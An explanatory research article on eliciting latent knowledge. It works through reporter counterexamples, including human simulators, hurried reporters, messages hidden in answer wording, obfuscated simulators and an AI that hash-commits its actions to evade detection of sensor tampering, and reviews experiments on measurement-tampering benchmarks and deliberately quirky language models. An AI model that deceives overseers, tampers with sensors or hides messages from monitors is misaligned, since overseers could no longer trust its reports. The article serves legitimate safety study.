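The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Christiano supposes that the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would show. The task is to explain why the model produces so many paired firings. A first estimate treats all cells as independent. Under this assumption, the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% to about 0.75%, and the two sensors' firings are unrelated. A better estimate includes the chance that a glider appears on the right diagonal,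 meets no obstacle and moves past both sensors under the rules.

Christiano puts the chance of a glider at about 0.004% per cell and uses this as his estimate of the rate of paired firings. That is forty times the coincidence rate but less than half the rate the scientists saw. The figure matches 4 × 0.1^5, which accounts for the five live cells in each of the glider's four shapes but ignores the cells that must be dead. Requiring the other four cells of the glider's three-by-three box to be dead lowers the estimate to about 0.0026%. Christiano calls his estimate "incredibly simple" and notes errors in both directions, since gliders can also form later and debris is more common than the independence assumption suggests.

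The explanation can then serve as a detector. When a new pair of firings occurs, the scientists check whether a glider appeared in the model's simulation and had a clear path. Christiano told a reader that the scientists don't need to understand the explanation, because they know how their model works even though they don't know how the world works.

Other causes complicate this. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and *acorns*, small patterns that grow into a large mess, account for the rest. The scientists flag a new case if they find any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the correlation in training but doesn't cover that case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99% of the correlation, so they flag every pair caused by an acorn.

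The same rule would probably flag some real gliders. The explanation was about gliders that form by chance at the start, but gliders can also come from a glider gun, a pattern that emits them one after another. Christiano accepts that a detector of anything unusual would not solve ELK. Christiano suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings, which would be the glider and not the gun, but isn't sure that this will work. Allowing explanations to be split into cases creates a worse problem. Any new case has some feature that the training cases rarely have, and an explanation restricted to cases without that feature still covers nearly all the training data, so the scientists would flag every new case. Christiano hopes to find a form of explanation that rules out such splits.

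A program could easily check whether a glider appeared and had a clear path. But the post gives no general procedure for finding the explanation or for measuring how much of a correlation it covers, and these are the parts that would have to work on a real model.

### Attempts and alternatives

Nobody appears to have published a working version of either example. *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, a contest entry by Viteri, came closest, but it describes a planned experiment and has no results. Two neural networks, representing the human and the machine, would learn to predict a cellular automaton (a grid world with local rules, such as Life). Their sensors would blur the grid, for example by reporting only the maximum of each two-by-two square, and their actions would flip cells. The machine's network would train for longer to give it a deeper model. A third function would then learn to translate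 machine states into human states, so that predicting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then predicting.

A translator can cheat on a test like this by translating every state into the empty grid, as the earlier Life post pointed out. An empty grid stays empty, so the two routes always agree. Viteri considers a similar trick and replies that new observations would defeat it, since someone who believes the world is empty must change their mind when they see a live cell. That seems right for the empty grid. But Viteri also expects that where people would be fooled about even the next step, the translator would learn a "white lie", a false human belief that happens to give the right forecast. That is close to the failure ELK is meant to prevent, and the experiment could have measured how often it happens.

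Researchers have taken the glider exercise further on neural networks than on Life. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a plan to find a formal explanation of why a model does well on its training data, then look for new inputs that are outliers in the features the explanation uses. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the broader idea of detecting anomalies from a model's internal features, using language models with planted quirks. Their detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well in some cases, but this is weak evidence about whether the search for explanations would work.

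Life may also not be the best automaton for the purpose. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* praises Life's simple, deterministic rules but points out that its objects often vanish and that most collisions destroy both objects. Different grids can also lead to the same next grid, so a reporter that reads only the current grid may not have enough information to tell whether a glider was there earlier. In a reversible automaton such as Critters, which the post recommends, the current grid always determines the earlier ones, although recovering them may take a lot of computation.

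## Training strategies written as loss functions, and the reporters that defeat them

A builder who can't get better labels can add a penalty to the loss. Christiano and colleagues give the general form in pseudocode. Each training step draws a video and an action sequence from the data, samples the predictor's internal state *z*, takes a question from a person and runs the reporter on it. Training then minimises

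*question-answering loss + λ × regularizer*

where a good answer has a loss of 0 and λ is a fixed weight, 0.1 in their code. The regularizer can depend on the question, on *z* and on the reporter's own parameters.

The parameters matter because of the theorem Friedl and colleagues proved about strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. The theorem doesn't apply to a penalty on the parameters, because such a penalty can distinguish two reporters that give the same answers in training. But the penalty may still be lower for the wrong reporter. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center also warned entrants that a breaker will usually propose a model that chooses its outputs to minimise whatever loss the builder wrote down. Many of the reporters that defeat a penalty are designed this way.

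### Complexity

The simplest penalty is the squared L2 norm of the reporter's parameters (the sum of their squares), which Christiano and colleagues use to stand for complexity in general. It is meant to favor the direct translator, which would only have to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, over the human simulator, which would have to contain the whole human model, a method of inference, and a way to extract the observations. A builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator needs only a few concepts.

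The breaker replies by keeping the human the same and making the predictor larger. If the predictor works with fields, then to count the people in the room, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to bodies. Each extra layer makes the translator longer without changing the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics has a limited number of layers, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

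The norm is hard to check by machine because many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a checker would have to find the smallest norm for each reporter. Logic gates are easier to count. In the toy vault, *D*, the XOR of *k* hidden bits, records whether the diamond is there, and the camera shows *C = D OR T*, where *T* marks tampering. The translator needs *k* − 1 two-input XOR gates. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because the answer depends on all *k* bits and each gate combines at most two wires into one. This bound applies to every good reporter, as a preference claim requires.

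The human in the vault repeats what the camera shows, which takes no gates, so the penalty would favour the simulator from *k* = 2. To make the comparison less one-sided, suppose that the human's reasoning takes 5 gates and that no bad reporter for the task uses fewer. The penalty then favours the translator up to *k* = 5, is equal for both at *k* = 6, and favours the simulator from *k* = 7.

These numbers assume that the reporter can read the hidden bits, *T* and the finished forecast *C*, but nothing in between. Other assumptions change the winner:

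| What the reporter can read | Translator's gates | Simulator's gates | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden bits, *T* and *C* | *k* − 1 | 5 | simulator from *k* = 7 |
| the same, plus *D* | 0 | 5 | always the translator |
| hidden bits and *T* only | *k* − 1 | *k* + 5 | always the translator |

The natural way to compute *D OR T* is to compute *D* first, so a builder could reasonably ask why the predictor's state doesn't contain *D*. Even if the predictor stored only the XOR of all the bits but one, the translator would need just one more gate. Without *C*, the simulator has to compute the camera picture, which takes *k* gates before the human reasoning starts. The Game of Life version also left open whether extracting the observations counts toward the simulator's computation. The phrase "a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state" fits all three rows of the table, but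 the breaker wins in only one of them.

The weight λ makes no difference as long as both reporters have a loss of 0, but one wrong label makes it matter. At *k* = 3 the translator uses 3 fewer gates than the other reporter, so its penalty is 0.3 lower when λ is 0.1. Suppose the training set also includes a tampered state with no diamond, which the human labels "yes". If the loss is the number of answers that differ from the labels, the translator's loss is 1, and the other reporter has the lower total. If the loss is the average over the nine training states, the translator's loss is only 1/9, and it has the lower total.

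### Computation time

The speed penalty increases the loss according to how long the reporter takes to answer, measured by reading the clock before and after. Christiano and colleagues note that in practice a programmer would calculate the time from the architecture and the input, which gives gradient descent a usable signal. A checker should count operations too, since clock readings vary from run to run.

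Penalties on time and on length can differ, as with the patterns in the Game of Life. A loop that XORs *k* bits is about equally long for any *k* but takes *k* − 1 steps to run, so only the time penalty grows with *k* as the gate count does.

Penalising computation time is meant to favour the translator, which can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator must reason through the human's model to answer even one question. The breaker defeats this by supposing that the predictor has, say, 10^13 nodes, so that just looking at the relevant ones is slow, and that the training questions take little inference in the human's model. Inferences that are hopeless for the simulator, such as recovering a message from encrypted text, may also be hopeless for the predictor, in which case they give the translator no advantage. The builder's best hope is a dataset of questions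 that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. A checker can time both reporters on any dataset the builder submits, but testing can't confirm that no such dataset exists.

A refined version penalises dependence on downstream variables, the ones the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes at the end, and an honest reporter shouldn't need it. To implement this, Christiano and colleagues treat the sampling of *z* as a fixed computation applied to random noise. The reporter receives the noise instead of *z*, and the loss penalises the time it takes to recompute whatever it needs.

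Their pseudocode has two mistakes here. The regularizer passes *z* to the reporter but has itself received only the noise, so the program would stop immediately. The second mistake is worse because it would cause no error message. The sampling function returns the noise first and the sample second, but the loss function unpacks them in the opposite order. The reporter would therefore receive the finished sample, which the penalty was meant to withhold, and an experimenter would unknowingly test a different strategy.

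With that corrected, the penalty puts the vault in the third row of the table, where the translator always beats the plain simulator. The breaker needs a more sophisticated reporter, and Christiano and colleagues describe one that exploits the fact that what people will believe can be settled before what is true. For example, a robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond forever, and only later steal the diamond. To save time, the reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* people will think it is.

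The vault can reproduce this with a small change to the training set. Suppose that in 10% of the training states someone has tampered with the camera but the diamond is still there, so the human's "yes" is correct. The hurried reporter checks *T*, answers "yes" if it is 1, and otherwise computes the XOR. If checking *T* takes one step, the hurried reporter takes 1 + 0.9(*k* − 1) steps on average, and the translator takes *k* − 1. These are equal at *k* = 11, and the hurried reporter takes fewer steps from *k* = 12. It makes no mistakes in training, but it answers "yes" in every tampered state where the diamond is gone. If the fraction of tampered training states is *p* instead of 10%, the hurried reporter takes fewer steps on average once *k* exceeds 1 + 1/*p*.

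### Working with other predictors

The direct translator depends on how one particular predictor stores its knowledge, whereas the human simulator needs only the video and so would work with almost any predictor. This suggests penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

Christiano and colleagues estimate the number indirectly. For a reporter *r* and a predictor *p*, let *I(p, r)* measure how implausible the reporter's answers look to a person who sees what *p* predicts. Define *S(p) = I(p, r) + |p|²*, where *|p|²* is the squared norm of the predictor's parameters. Starting from the real predictor *p₀*, the program searches for an alternative *p′* that makes *S* as small as possible. The penalty is

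*S(p₀) − S(p′) + |r|²*

If the reporter would work equally well with a much simpler predictor, *S(p′)* is low and the penalty is high. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could lower its penalty by making the search too hard. If the search finds nothing better than *p₀*, the first two terms cancel.

In a small world, a checker can count the predictors a reporter works with instead of searching. Suppose the vault's predictor may store each hidden bit either as it is or inverted, which gives 2^*k* possible predictors. A translator that XORs the stored bits is right when an even number of them are inverted, so it works with half of the predictors. With the other half, it contradicts the camera in every untampered state. The simulator works with all of them. If the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the count, it is *k* − 1 for the translator and *k* for the simulator. Adding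 this to the number of gates gives 2*k* − 2 for the translator and *k* + 5 for the simulator, assuming again that the reporter can read *C*. The tie moves from *k* = 6 to *k* = 7, so the penalty keeps the translator's total below the simulator's for only one more hidden bit.

The breaker in the original report has a different reply. A bad reporter can spot-check the predictor and give nonsense answers if it isn't the expected one, so the reporter works with only one predictor. The check takes little computation if the predictor is simple to describe, like a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms. The vault can't reproduce this counterexample. Any *k* − 1 of the stored bits look random whichever of them are inverted, so the check would have to read them all and would take more computation than the translator. Reproducing it would require a world with local rules, such as the Game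 of Life, where looking at a few neighbouring cells could reveal the wrong rules. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that a good predictor must represent the world's initial state, including the people in it, which can't be simple to describe.

### Consistency across inputs

A simulator can give a plausible answer to every question, yet the distribution of its answers over many inputs can reveal that it is a simulator. The last penalty in the report is based on a person's judgment of how implausible that distribution is. Computing it involves choosing a quantity that people can describe in words, running the predictor and the reporter on many inputs, and tallying the answers for the person to judge.

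Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Overall, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. But some actions have a property *X*, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. Given *X*, the predictor's probability is 49% for tampering and 50% for the diamond looking safe. People can notice *X* but don't see its significance, so they put the chance of tampering at 1% and the chance that the diamond looks safe at 2%.

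The simulator takes the 50% probability that the diamond looks safe from the predictor, and the explanation from the human. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 50% × 50% = 25% of cases, and a safe diamond in another 25%. A footnote in the report describes this method.

The same method gives the chance of both events, if people treat them as independent. Before seeing the video, they put the chance of both at 1% × 1% = 0.01% and the chance of at least one at 1.99%. Once the diamond looks safe, the chance of both is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%. Multiplying by the predictor's 50% gives 0.25%. The report's figure of 0.5% seems to leave out this multiplication.

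| Given *X* | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| tampering | 25% | 49% |
| diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| both, if they were independent | 6.25% | 0.49% |
| both, as reported | 0.25% | 0.49% |

The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the simulator's answers are negatively correlated (about −0.32, where the printed figure would give −0.31) and the translator's are uncorrelated. According to another footnote, the two events might not be independent in reality, because the vault may have the resources for only one of them. Even then, the simulator's correlation would be more negative than the translator's.

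But a checker can't simply penalize negative correlations, because the sign depends on whether people underestimate or overestimate how often the diamond looks safe. If the predictor's figure were 1% instead of 50%, the simulator would report both events together in 0.005% of cases, twice the rate expected if they were independent, and the correlation would be positive. So the checker first has to compare the human's estimate with the predictor's. It also needs a formula to replace the person who judges implausibility.

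The reporter that defeats this penalty simulates the human, finds places where the simulation would create a suspicious correlation, and shifts its answers to offset it without changing what they imply about the video. It could even look more consistent than the translator. The builder hopes that faking consistency over a random choice of inputs takes too much work. Christiano and colleagues compare this to results in complexity theory, where a weak verifier questions several provers who can't communicate and so have trouble agreeing on a false story.

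The cheating reporter has to identify the human's errors to shift its answers in the right direction, and running the full predictor many times to find them would take a lot of computation. The breaker supposes that a model of intermediate size can find the same errors. If the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate one 2*N* and the predictor 10^12 × *N*, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still be faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues call this a rough sketch and say that a careful evaluation would require writing out both the checks and the cheating algorithm. Making the task machine-checked would require someone to write out both.

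### Contest proposals in the vault

Several contest entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator gives the same answer in two worlds that look alike. In the vault with *k* = 3, the translator's answer *D* is "yes" in 8 of the 16 states, so it carries 1 bit of information. The simulator's answer *C* is "yes" in 12 states and carries only 0.81 bits, so the reward favours the translator.

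The Alignment Research Center replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed and picks some world that fits the observations. In the vault, it could answer *C* when *T* is 0 and the first hidden bit when *T* is 1. This reporter makes no mistakes in training, answers "yes" in 8 of the 16 states, as the translator does, and is wrong in half of the tampered states. The builder could instead reward answers that change whenever a single hidden bit flips. The translator would then win, because flipping any bit flips an XOR. The breaker would have to find a different world.

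Other entrants rewarded answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter can exploit this by hiding messages in its wording. With sixteen ways to phrase "yes" and sixteen to phrase "no", its choice of phrase could identify the vault's state exactly, even if the answers themselves were misleading. If the builder restricts the wording, the reporter can hide the message in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC gave only honorable mentions to entries that could be defeated through wording, and prizes to those that could be defeated only by hiding messages in the details of an imagined world. It thought the second method required a substantial extra assumption, that the reporter can encode its message efficiently while keeping its story consistent.

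Sam Marks proposed that the reporter should be continuous. If a robber puts a false screen in front of the camera faster and faster, the simulator's answer changes abruptly once the screen goes up between two frames, though the world has hardly changed. But a small change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world, as when a predictor stores sentences and someone inserts the word "not". The vault is an extreme case. There are 64 ways to choose a state and flip one of its four bits. The translator's answer changes in 48 of them and the simulator's in 32, so a penalty on change favours the simulator. The translator's greater sensitivity is a disadvantage here, although it could have favoured the translator over the random-seed reporter.

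Compressing the predictor's state also reverses an earlier result. This strategy keeps just enough information to answer questions, in the hope that this won't be enough to work out what people will believe. *C* wins with 0.81 bits if the builder asks for the smallest summary, but *D* wins if the builder penalises summaries that reveal the camera picture, because *C* reveals it completely. ARC's counterexample for large worlds is a compressor that computes what people would believe and stores only that. The obvious way to do this goes through every possible world, and ARC says it isn't clear that a feasible way exists.

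Abram Demski's entry uses the reporter to define causal interventions. It makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer, for example to "the diamond is gone", and reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation. The reporter then answers further questions, and a person judges whether the new answers make sense. The bad reporter reserves one part of the state as a signal. If the signal looks altered, the reporter treats it as a description of an imagined situation and answers as a person would if told about that situation. This gives the bad reporter no advantage in the plain vault, where flipping one hidden bit is already the smallest possible change. A breaker could create an advantage by storing each hidden bit three times and having the translator take a majority vote, since a genuine intervention would then have to change two values and a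 fake one only a single idle bit.

One family of strategies succeeds in the vault. Entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next. If each predictor has one more hidden bit than the last, keeping the honest translator incurs a penalty of one gate at each step, while switching to the simulator incurs a penalty of 5. The loss therefore favours the translator however large *k* becomes. ARC replies that a predictor may at some point adopt an entirely new way of predicting, even if it gives the new method little weight at first. In the vault, this would mean gaining six or more hidden bits in a single step.

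### What a finite program can exhibit

A program can fully confirm a counterexample if the breaker supplies one small world, one exact penalty and one bad reporter. The counterexamples with the continuity, random-seed and hurried reporters meet this condition, as does the complexity counterexample at *k* = 7.

But a builder can easily answer any single case by adjusting the penalty. If the penalty excludes the first ten gates, the vault with *k* = 7 is no longer a counterexample. To defeat complexity penalties as a class, the breaker needs worlds in which the gap keeps growing, so that no fixed allowance is enough. Five of the nine features that the Alignment Research Center listed for contest entrants involve something "arbitrarily" large or severe. The same rules advise entrants to have at least one concrete case with all nine features, in which they can confirm that their regularizer favors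 the translator. But no single finite case can have all nine if "arbitrarily" is taken literally. A program can test only finitely many values of *k*, so a claim about every *k* needs a proof.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* includes a family of counterexamples of increasing size that needs only arithmetic. A builder might call a state suspicious if a short series of actions would make something look wrong. The breaker supposes that after 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering, it takes *N* steps to undo the work and reveal the problem. The post says that 1,100 steps of tampering would take longer to undo than tampering from scratch. That can't be right, because undoing them takes only 100 steps, while the post's example of a simple tampering attempt takes 200. Undoing takes longer only if *N* exceeds 200, which means more than 2,100 steps of tampering. With that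 correction, the most heavily tampered states look the safest.

Some counterexamples also depend on unproved mathematics. Several entrants wanted to penalise reporters that another model could easily adapt to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered with a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can adapt it. The extreme version relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which disguises programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the disguised forms of two equally long programs that do the same thing. ARC says that many people think this is possible, and that simpler disguises would be enough for the entries it received. A program can confirm that a particular disguise defeats a particular method of adaptation, but not that it would defeat every feasible one.

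| Counterexample | What a finite program can show | What the general claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large predictor, against complexity | *k* = 7 in the vault | a gap that grows without limit |
| Easy human inference, against time | one dataset | a growing gap on every allowed dataset |
| Hurried reporter, against downstream dependence | *k* = 12, with 10% tampered states | larger *k* if the builder changes the charges |
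| Spot check, against working with many predictors | one world with local rules | larger worlds that stay simple to describe |
| Faked consistency | one set of checks and one cheating reporter | a cheap intermediate model as the predictor grows |
| Random seed, against varied answers | *k* = 3 | other worlds for other measures of variety |
| Messages in invented details | a small world with free details | an efficient code in larger worlds |
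| Discontinuous state, against continuity | *k* = 3 | other worlds for other measures of distance |
| Compression by simulating people | a world small enough to enumerate | an efficient method for large worlds |
| Fake causal intervention | three copies of each bit and an idle bit | more copies if the builder charges more for the signal |
| Disguised simulator | one disguise and one method of adaptation | a proof or assumption about obfuscation |

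Under ARC's worst-case rule, the breaker may stipulate that a predictor is enormous or that a robber is very competent. But the breaker can't stipulate that a mathematical conjecture, such as one about obfuscation, is true, because if it is false, it is false in every possible world. A checker should therefore record any such conjecture as a condition of the breaker's win.

Sometimes the breaker doesn't need the conjecture. Alignment Research Center describes an AI that commits to a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if they don't match. Changing any one action then cuts the power and prevents the tampering, so people can't recognise the plan by its resemblance to a more obvious one. This works only if nobody can find another useful series of actions with the same hash. A device that stored the whole list of actions would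 need more memory but no assumption about cryptography.

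## Small trained systems in which a reporter can be seen to fail

The counterexamples so far establish that a bad reporter exists, or that a penalty favours one. To find out whether gradient descent actually arrives at it, somebody has to train the networks. The experiment usually goes like this:

1. Train a predictor in a world where the experimenter knows the truth.
2. Hide the true answers, and keep only the labels that a fallible human or sensor would give.
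3. Train a reporter on those labels with the proposed strategy.
4. Score the reporter against the hidden answers, in cases where such labels would be wrong, because only these separate a direct translator from a human simulator.

### What to check before believing the score

A low score may mean that training produced a human simulator, or that the predictor never contained the answer, in which case no strategy could have done better. The usual check is to train another reporter on the true answers. If that reporter succeeds, the information was available, and its score is an upper bound for strategies that train without the true answers.

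*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports two upper bounds, because neither is quite right. Retraining the whole network can give too high a bound, since the network can learn to compute things that the predictor never did. A *linear probe* leaves the predictor unchanged and takes a weighted sum of its internal values, so it misses anything that the predictor stores in a more complicated form. In the toy vault these bounds can be far apart. If the predictor's state holds only the three hidden bits, a linear probe trained on the true answers can be right for at most 6 of their 8 combinations, because the diamond bit is their XOR. A bigger network can get all 8 right, but only by computing the XOR itself.

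The experimenter should also repeat everything with several random seeds and check that the failure they meant to plant is present. Even then, a failure is evidence about only one combination of data, architecture and optimiser. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) illustrates this with a related problem, in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose colour offers a misleading shortcut. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy after the relationship between colour and digit changed, while a network that saw only grey images reached 82%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90% and 93%, averaged over five seeds. The shortcut therefore seemed much more harmful with 500 images than with 2,000.

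More data may not help a reporter in the same way. Colour normally predicts the label imperfectly in such datasets, so a larger training set contains more exceptions to learn from, but in ELK the training set may contain none.

### A diamond in a Python list

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets for detecting *measurement tampering*, where an AI interferes with several sensors at once to make a bad outcome look good. For one dataset, they turned ARC's vault into thousands of short Python programs.

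Each program begins with a vault, essentially a Python list containing a `Diamond` object. A "protector" performs one to four actions on it and a "robber" performs three to five. Three print statements then act as sensors, showing how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The true answer is whether the list still contains a `Diamond` object at the end. The predictor is a small language model that reads the program, without its output, and predicts the sensor readings.

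In the simplest theft, the robber removes the diamond and all three sensors detect the loss. In a more deceptive example, the protector puts a hard rock in the vault, redefines the shine function so that it always returns 5, and redefines the description so that it always mentions a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond and no sensor detects the loss. The code for this example would crash as printed in the paper, and so would the version in Redwood's post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, because both pass the rock and its position to `insert` in the wrong order. The dataset's sensor readings come from running the programs, so they avoid this kind of error.

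The researchers wrote 29 easy action templates and 76 hard ones. The easy templates never lead to tampering, so programs that use only these make up the *trusted* set, where the sensors are always right. The *untrusted* set uses both. It stands for the plans of a more capable AI, which people can't follow well enough to label. There are eight versions of the dataset, each without a random quarter of the hard templates, and each has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training. The untrusted ones divide like this:

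| Sensors | Diamond | Name | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all positive | there | real positive | 8,000 |
| all positive | gone | fake positive | 2,000 |
| all negative | gone | negative | 7,000 |
| mixed | nearly always gone | inconsistent | 3,000 |

A reporter gets the program, the predictor and the sensor readings to train on, but no true answers for the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues measure how well it separates real positives from fake ones using the *AUROC*, the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. A perfect reporter gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A human simulator that says "yes, the diamond is there" for both kinds would also get 0.5.

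### Does this predictor know?

Redwood's fake positives almost never pass the toy vault's flip test, which checks whether changing the diamond bit changes the correct forecast. In these cases, all the sensors already indicate a diamond, and putting the diamond back would hardly ever change that. A perfect predictor could therefore ignore the diamond in the cases Redwood uses for scoring.

Roger and colleagues hoped that a real network wouldn't work this way. A model probably has to track what is in the list to forecast what a program prints, and having three sensors makes this more likely. They admit that no simple test can confirm this. They found that the true answer is easy to learn from the predictor when true labels are available, which is good evidence that the information is there but not that the predictor uses it.

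Another of their experiments makes me-too explanations based on "understanding the code" less convincing.

Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and many common words in the programs, with arbitrary letters. The predictor's forecasts got only slightly worse, and the reporters scored about the same. They take this as a hint that the models mostly rely on patterns in the data that have little to do with knowing Python.

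The researchers removed from the test set every program in which the diamond is safe but at least one sensor would have been positive without it. In the remaining cases, the vault is either untampered with a diamond or tampered without one, so a reporter that answers "has anyone tampered?" does as well as one that answers "is the diamond there?" Redwood accepts this because either answer would be enough to stop rewarding an AI for tampering. It is a gap for ELK, though, since a reporter should also give the right answer when someone has tampered with the camera and the diamond is still there.

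### Redwood's methods and their scores

The most successful method on the diamond data, *probing for evidence of tampering*, relies on the 3,000 programs with mixed readings. If one sensor indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate these programs from the trusted ones, hoping it would also react to tampering that had fooled every sensor. It scored 0.93. A *dirtiness probe*, which learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, scored 0.91. This method depends on the fake positives looking stranger than the real ones.

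*Exclusion fine-tuning* scored 0.89. It retrains the predictor's separate output for whether all three sensors will be positive, leaving out the untrusted positives, where the sensors may be wrong. It keeps training the forecasts for individual sensors on all the programs. The theory was that the predictor works out one fact about the diamond and uses it for every sensor, and that this training would preserve the fact while removing the combined output's connection to signs of tampering. But leaving the untrusted positives out of training altogether scored 0.90, so the researchers concluded that their theory probably didn't explain the method's success.

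How close these scores are to the upper bound is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. According to one passage, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, four methods did. A machine-checked task would have to specify in advance how near a score must be to count as close.

Results on the other datasets were weaker. In one of them, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target, forecast what an auditor would find, and decided whether the AI had really made the money. The true answers are therefore another model's opinion, which is less reliable than the contents of a list. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, but no other method came close. Probes trained on the trusted stories alone scored well below 0.5, which means their predictions tended to be the opposite of the truth.

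The task in the function correctness dataset is to judge whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. Every method scored poorly, and the simplest ones did best. But the predictor was also bad at forecasting test results, and even training on true answers, the upper bound meant to detect this kind of failure, worked badly. The poor scores are therefore little evidence about the reporters.

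Redwood doesn't present its successes as a solution to ELK. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than the general problem of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. One reason is that failed tampering may leave evidence, which the best method depends on. A breaker could remove that evidence by describing a robber whose tampering never succeeds only partially. No AI in these experiments tried to avoid detection, because the researchers wrote the tampering themselves and kept the data fixed.

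### Slow adoption, and a second attempt

Few researchers used the datasets at first. In a comment on Redwood's post, one reader who liked the project was "pretty disappointed" that the paper had only two citations and that nobody on LessWrong seemed to be using the benchmarks. The reader thought simpler datasets and a conference submission might have helped. They also doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant sensors for most of the important tasks people want AI to do, which would limit the value of even a perfect detector.

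Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reused two of the datasets in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The paper starts from the same ambiguity that makes ELK hard, where two different rules both fit the training labels. Its method, ACE, tries to learn both rules. It trains two classifiers to fit the trusted labels while confidently contradicting each other on a small share of the untrusted examples, the ones where they already disagree most. If this works, one classifier tracks the sensor readings and the other tracks whether the diamond is actually there.

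In this dataset, the sensors are positive whenever the diamond is there, so when the two classifiers disagree, the one that outputs "no" must be tracking the diamond. A builder who didn't know this would need some true labels to choose between the classifiers. The researchers also had to set a minimum rate of disagreement. They used 10%, about the real share of fake positives. In their experiments on other data, a minimum of 50% worked poorly when the real rate was lower.

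Over eight seeds, ACE came second on the diamond data, within 0.01 of Redwood's best method, without using any sensor readings from the untrusted set. It is more interesting than its rank suggests because it doesn't need a robber who sometimes fails.

Redwood's method did surprisingly well in the new experiments. Daniels and colleagues give its earlier scores as 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories, and got 0.985 and 0.961 themselves. They suspect the improvement came from small differences in the predictors, caused by random starting weights and the order of the data, and warn against comparing the two sets of results. They also used a 1-billion-parameter model for the stories, while Redwood's had 1.4 billion. An experiment that varied only the reporter's seed could have missed the difference in scores.

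### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the deception into the model rather than the data, as Redwood had. They trained language models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he thinks a city is the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. They trained one "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

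The reporter is a linear probe on one layer of the model. The researchers train it only on prompts with Alice, where the true answer and the model's own answer are meant to be the same, and then apply it to prompts with Bob. A probe that tracks the truth will still give Alice's answers, like a direct translator, while one that tracks the model's upcoming answer will give Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues report the share of a gap that each probe recovers:

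*(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on true answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method was logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, applied to the model's internal values for both possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap as calculated from the unrounded scores.

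The controls are good. A probe trained on the true answers in Bob's prompts recovered 98.4% of the gap, so even when the model answers as Bob, it still represents the truth almost fully. The researchers also tried probes with random weights, reversing any that did worse than chance on Alice's easy questions. Some of these separated true from false reasonably well, so one good probe isn't impressive.

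The percentages are easy to misread when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. On the question about capitals, the floor was an AUROC of 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. The best method overall recovered −103% of that gap, which means its AUROC was only about 0.04 below the floor.

These results show that a simple strategy can find the truth in a model that doesn't output it. They are much weaker evidence about the worst case, and a breaker could use other results from the same paper. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output, and so gave Bob's wrong answers. This is about the closest these experiments come to showing a human simulator emerge from training. To avoid it, the researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, measured only on the kind of question the probe was trained on. The rule worked here, but they proposed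 it after seeing that middle layers generalised better.

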